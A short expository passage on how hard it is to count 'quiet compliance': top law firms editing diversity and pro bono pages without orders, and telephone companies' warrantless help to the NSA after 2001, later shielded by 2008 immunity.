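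Quiet compliance is even harder to count. In July 2025, Reuters reviewed the websites of the 50 highest-earning law firms and found that 46 had removed or edited material about diversity and 17 had changed how they described free legal work in areas such as immigration. Most of those firms had never received an order. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some telephone companies other than Qwest helped the NSA collect communications without warrants, and the public did not learn of it until newspapers reported it more than four years later. Customers sued, but in 2008 Congress gave the companies that had cooperated immunity from the lawsuits.
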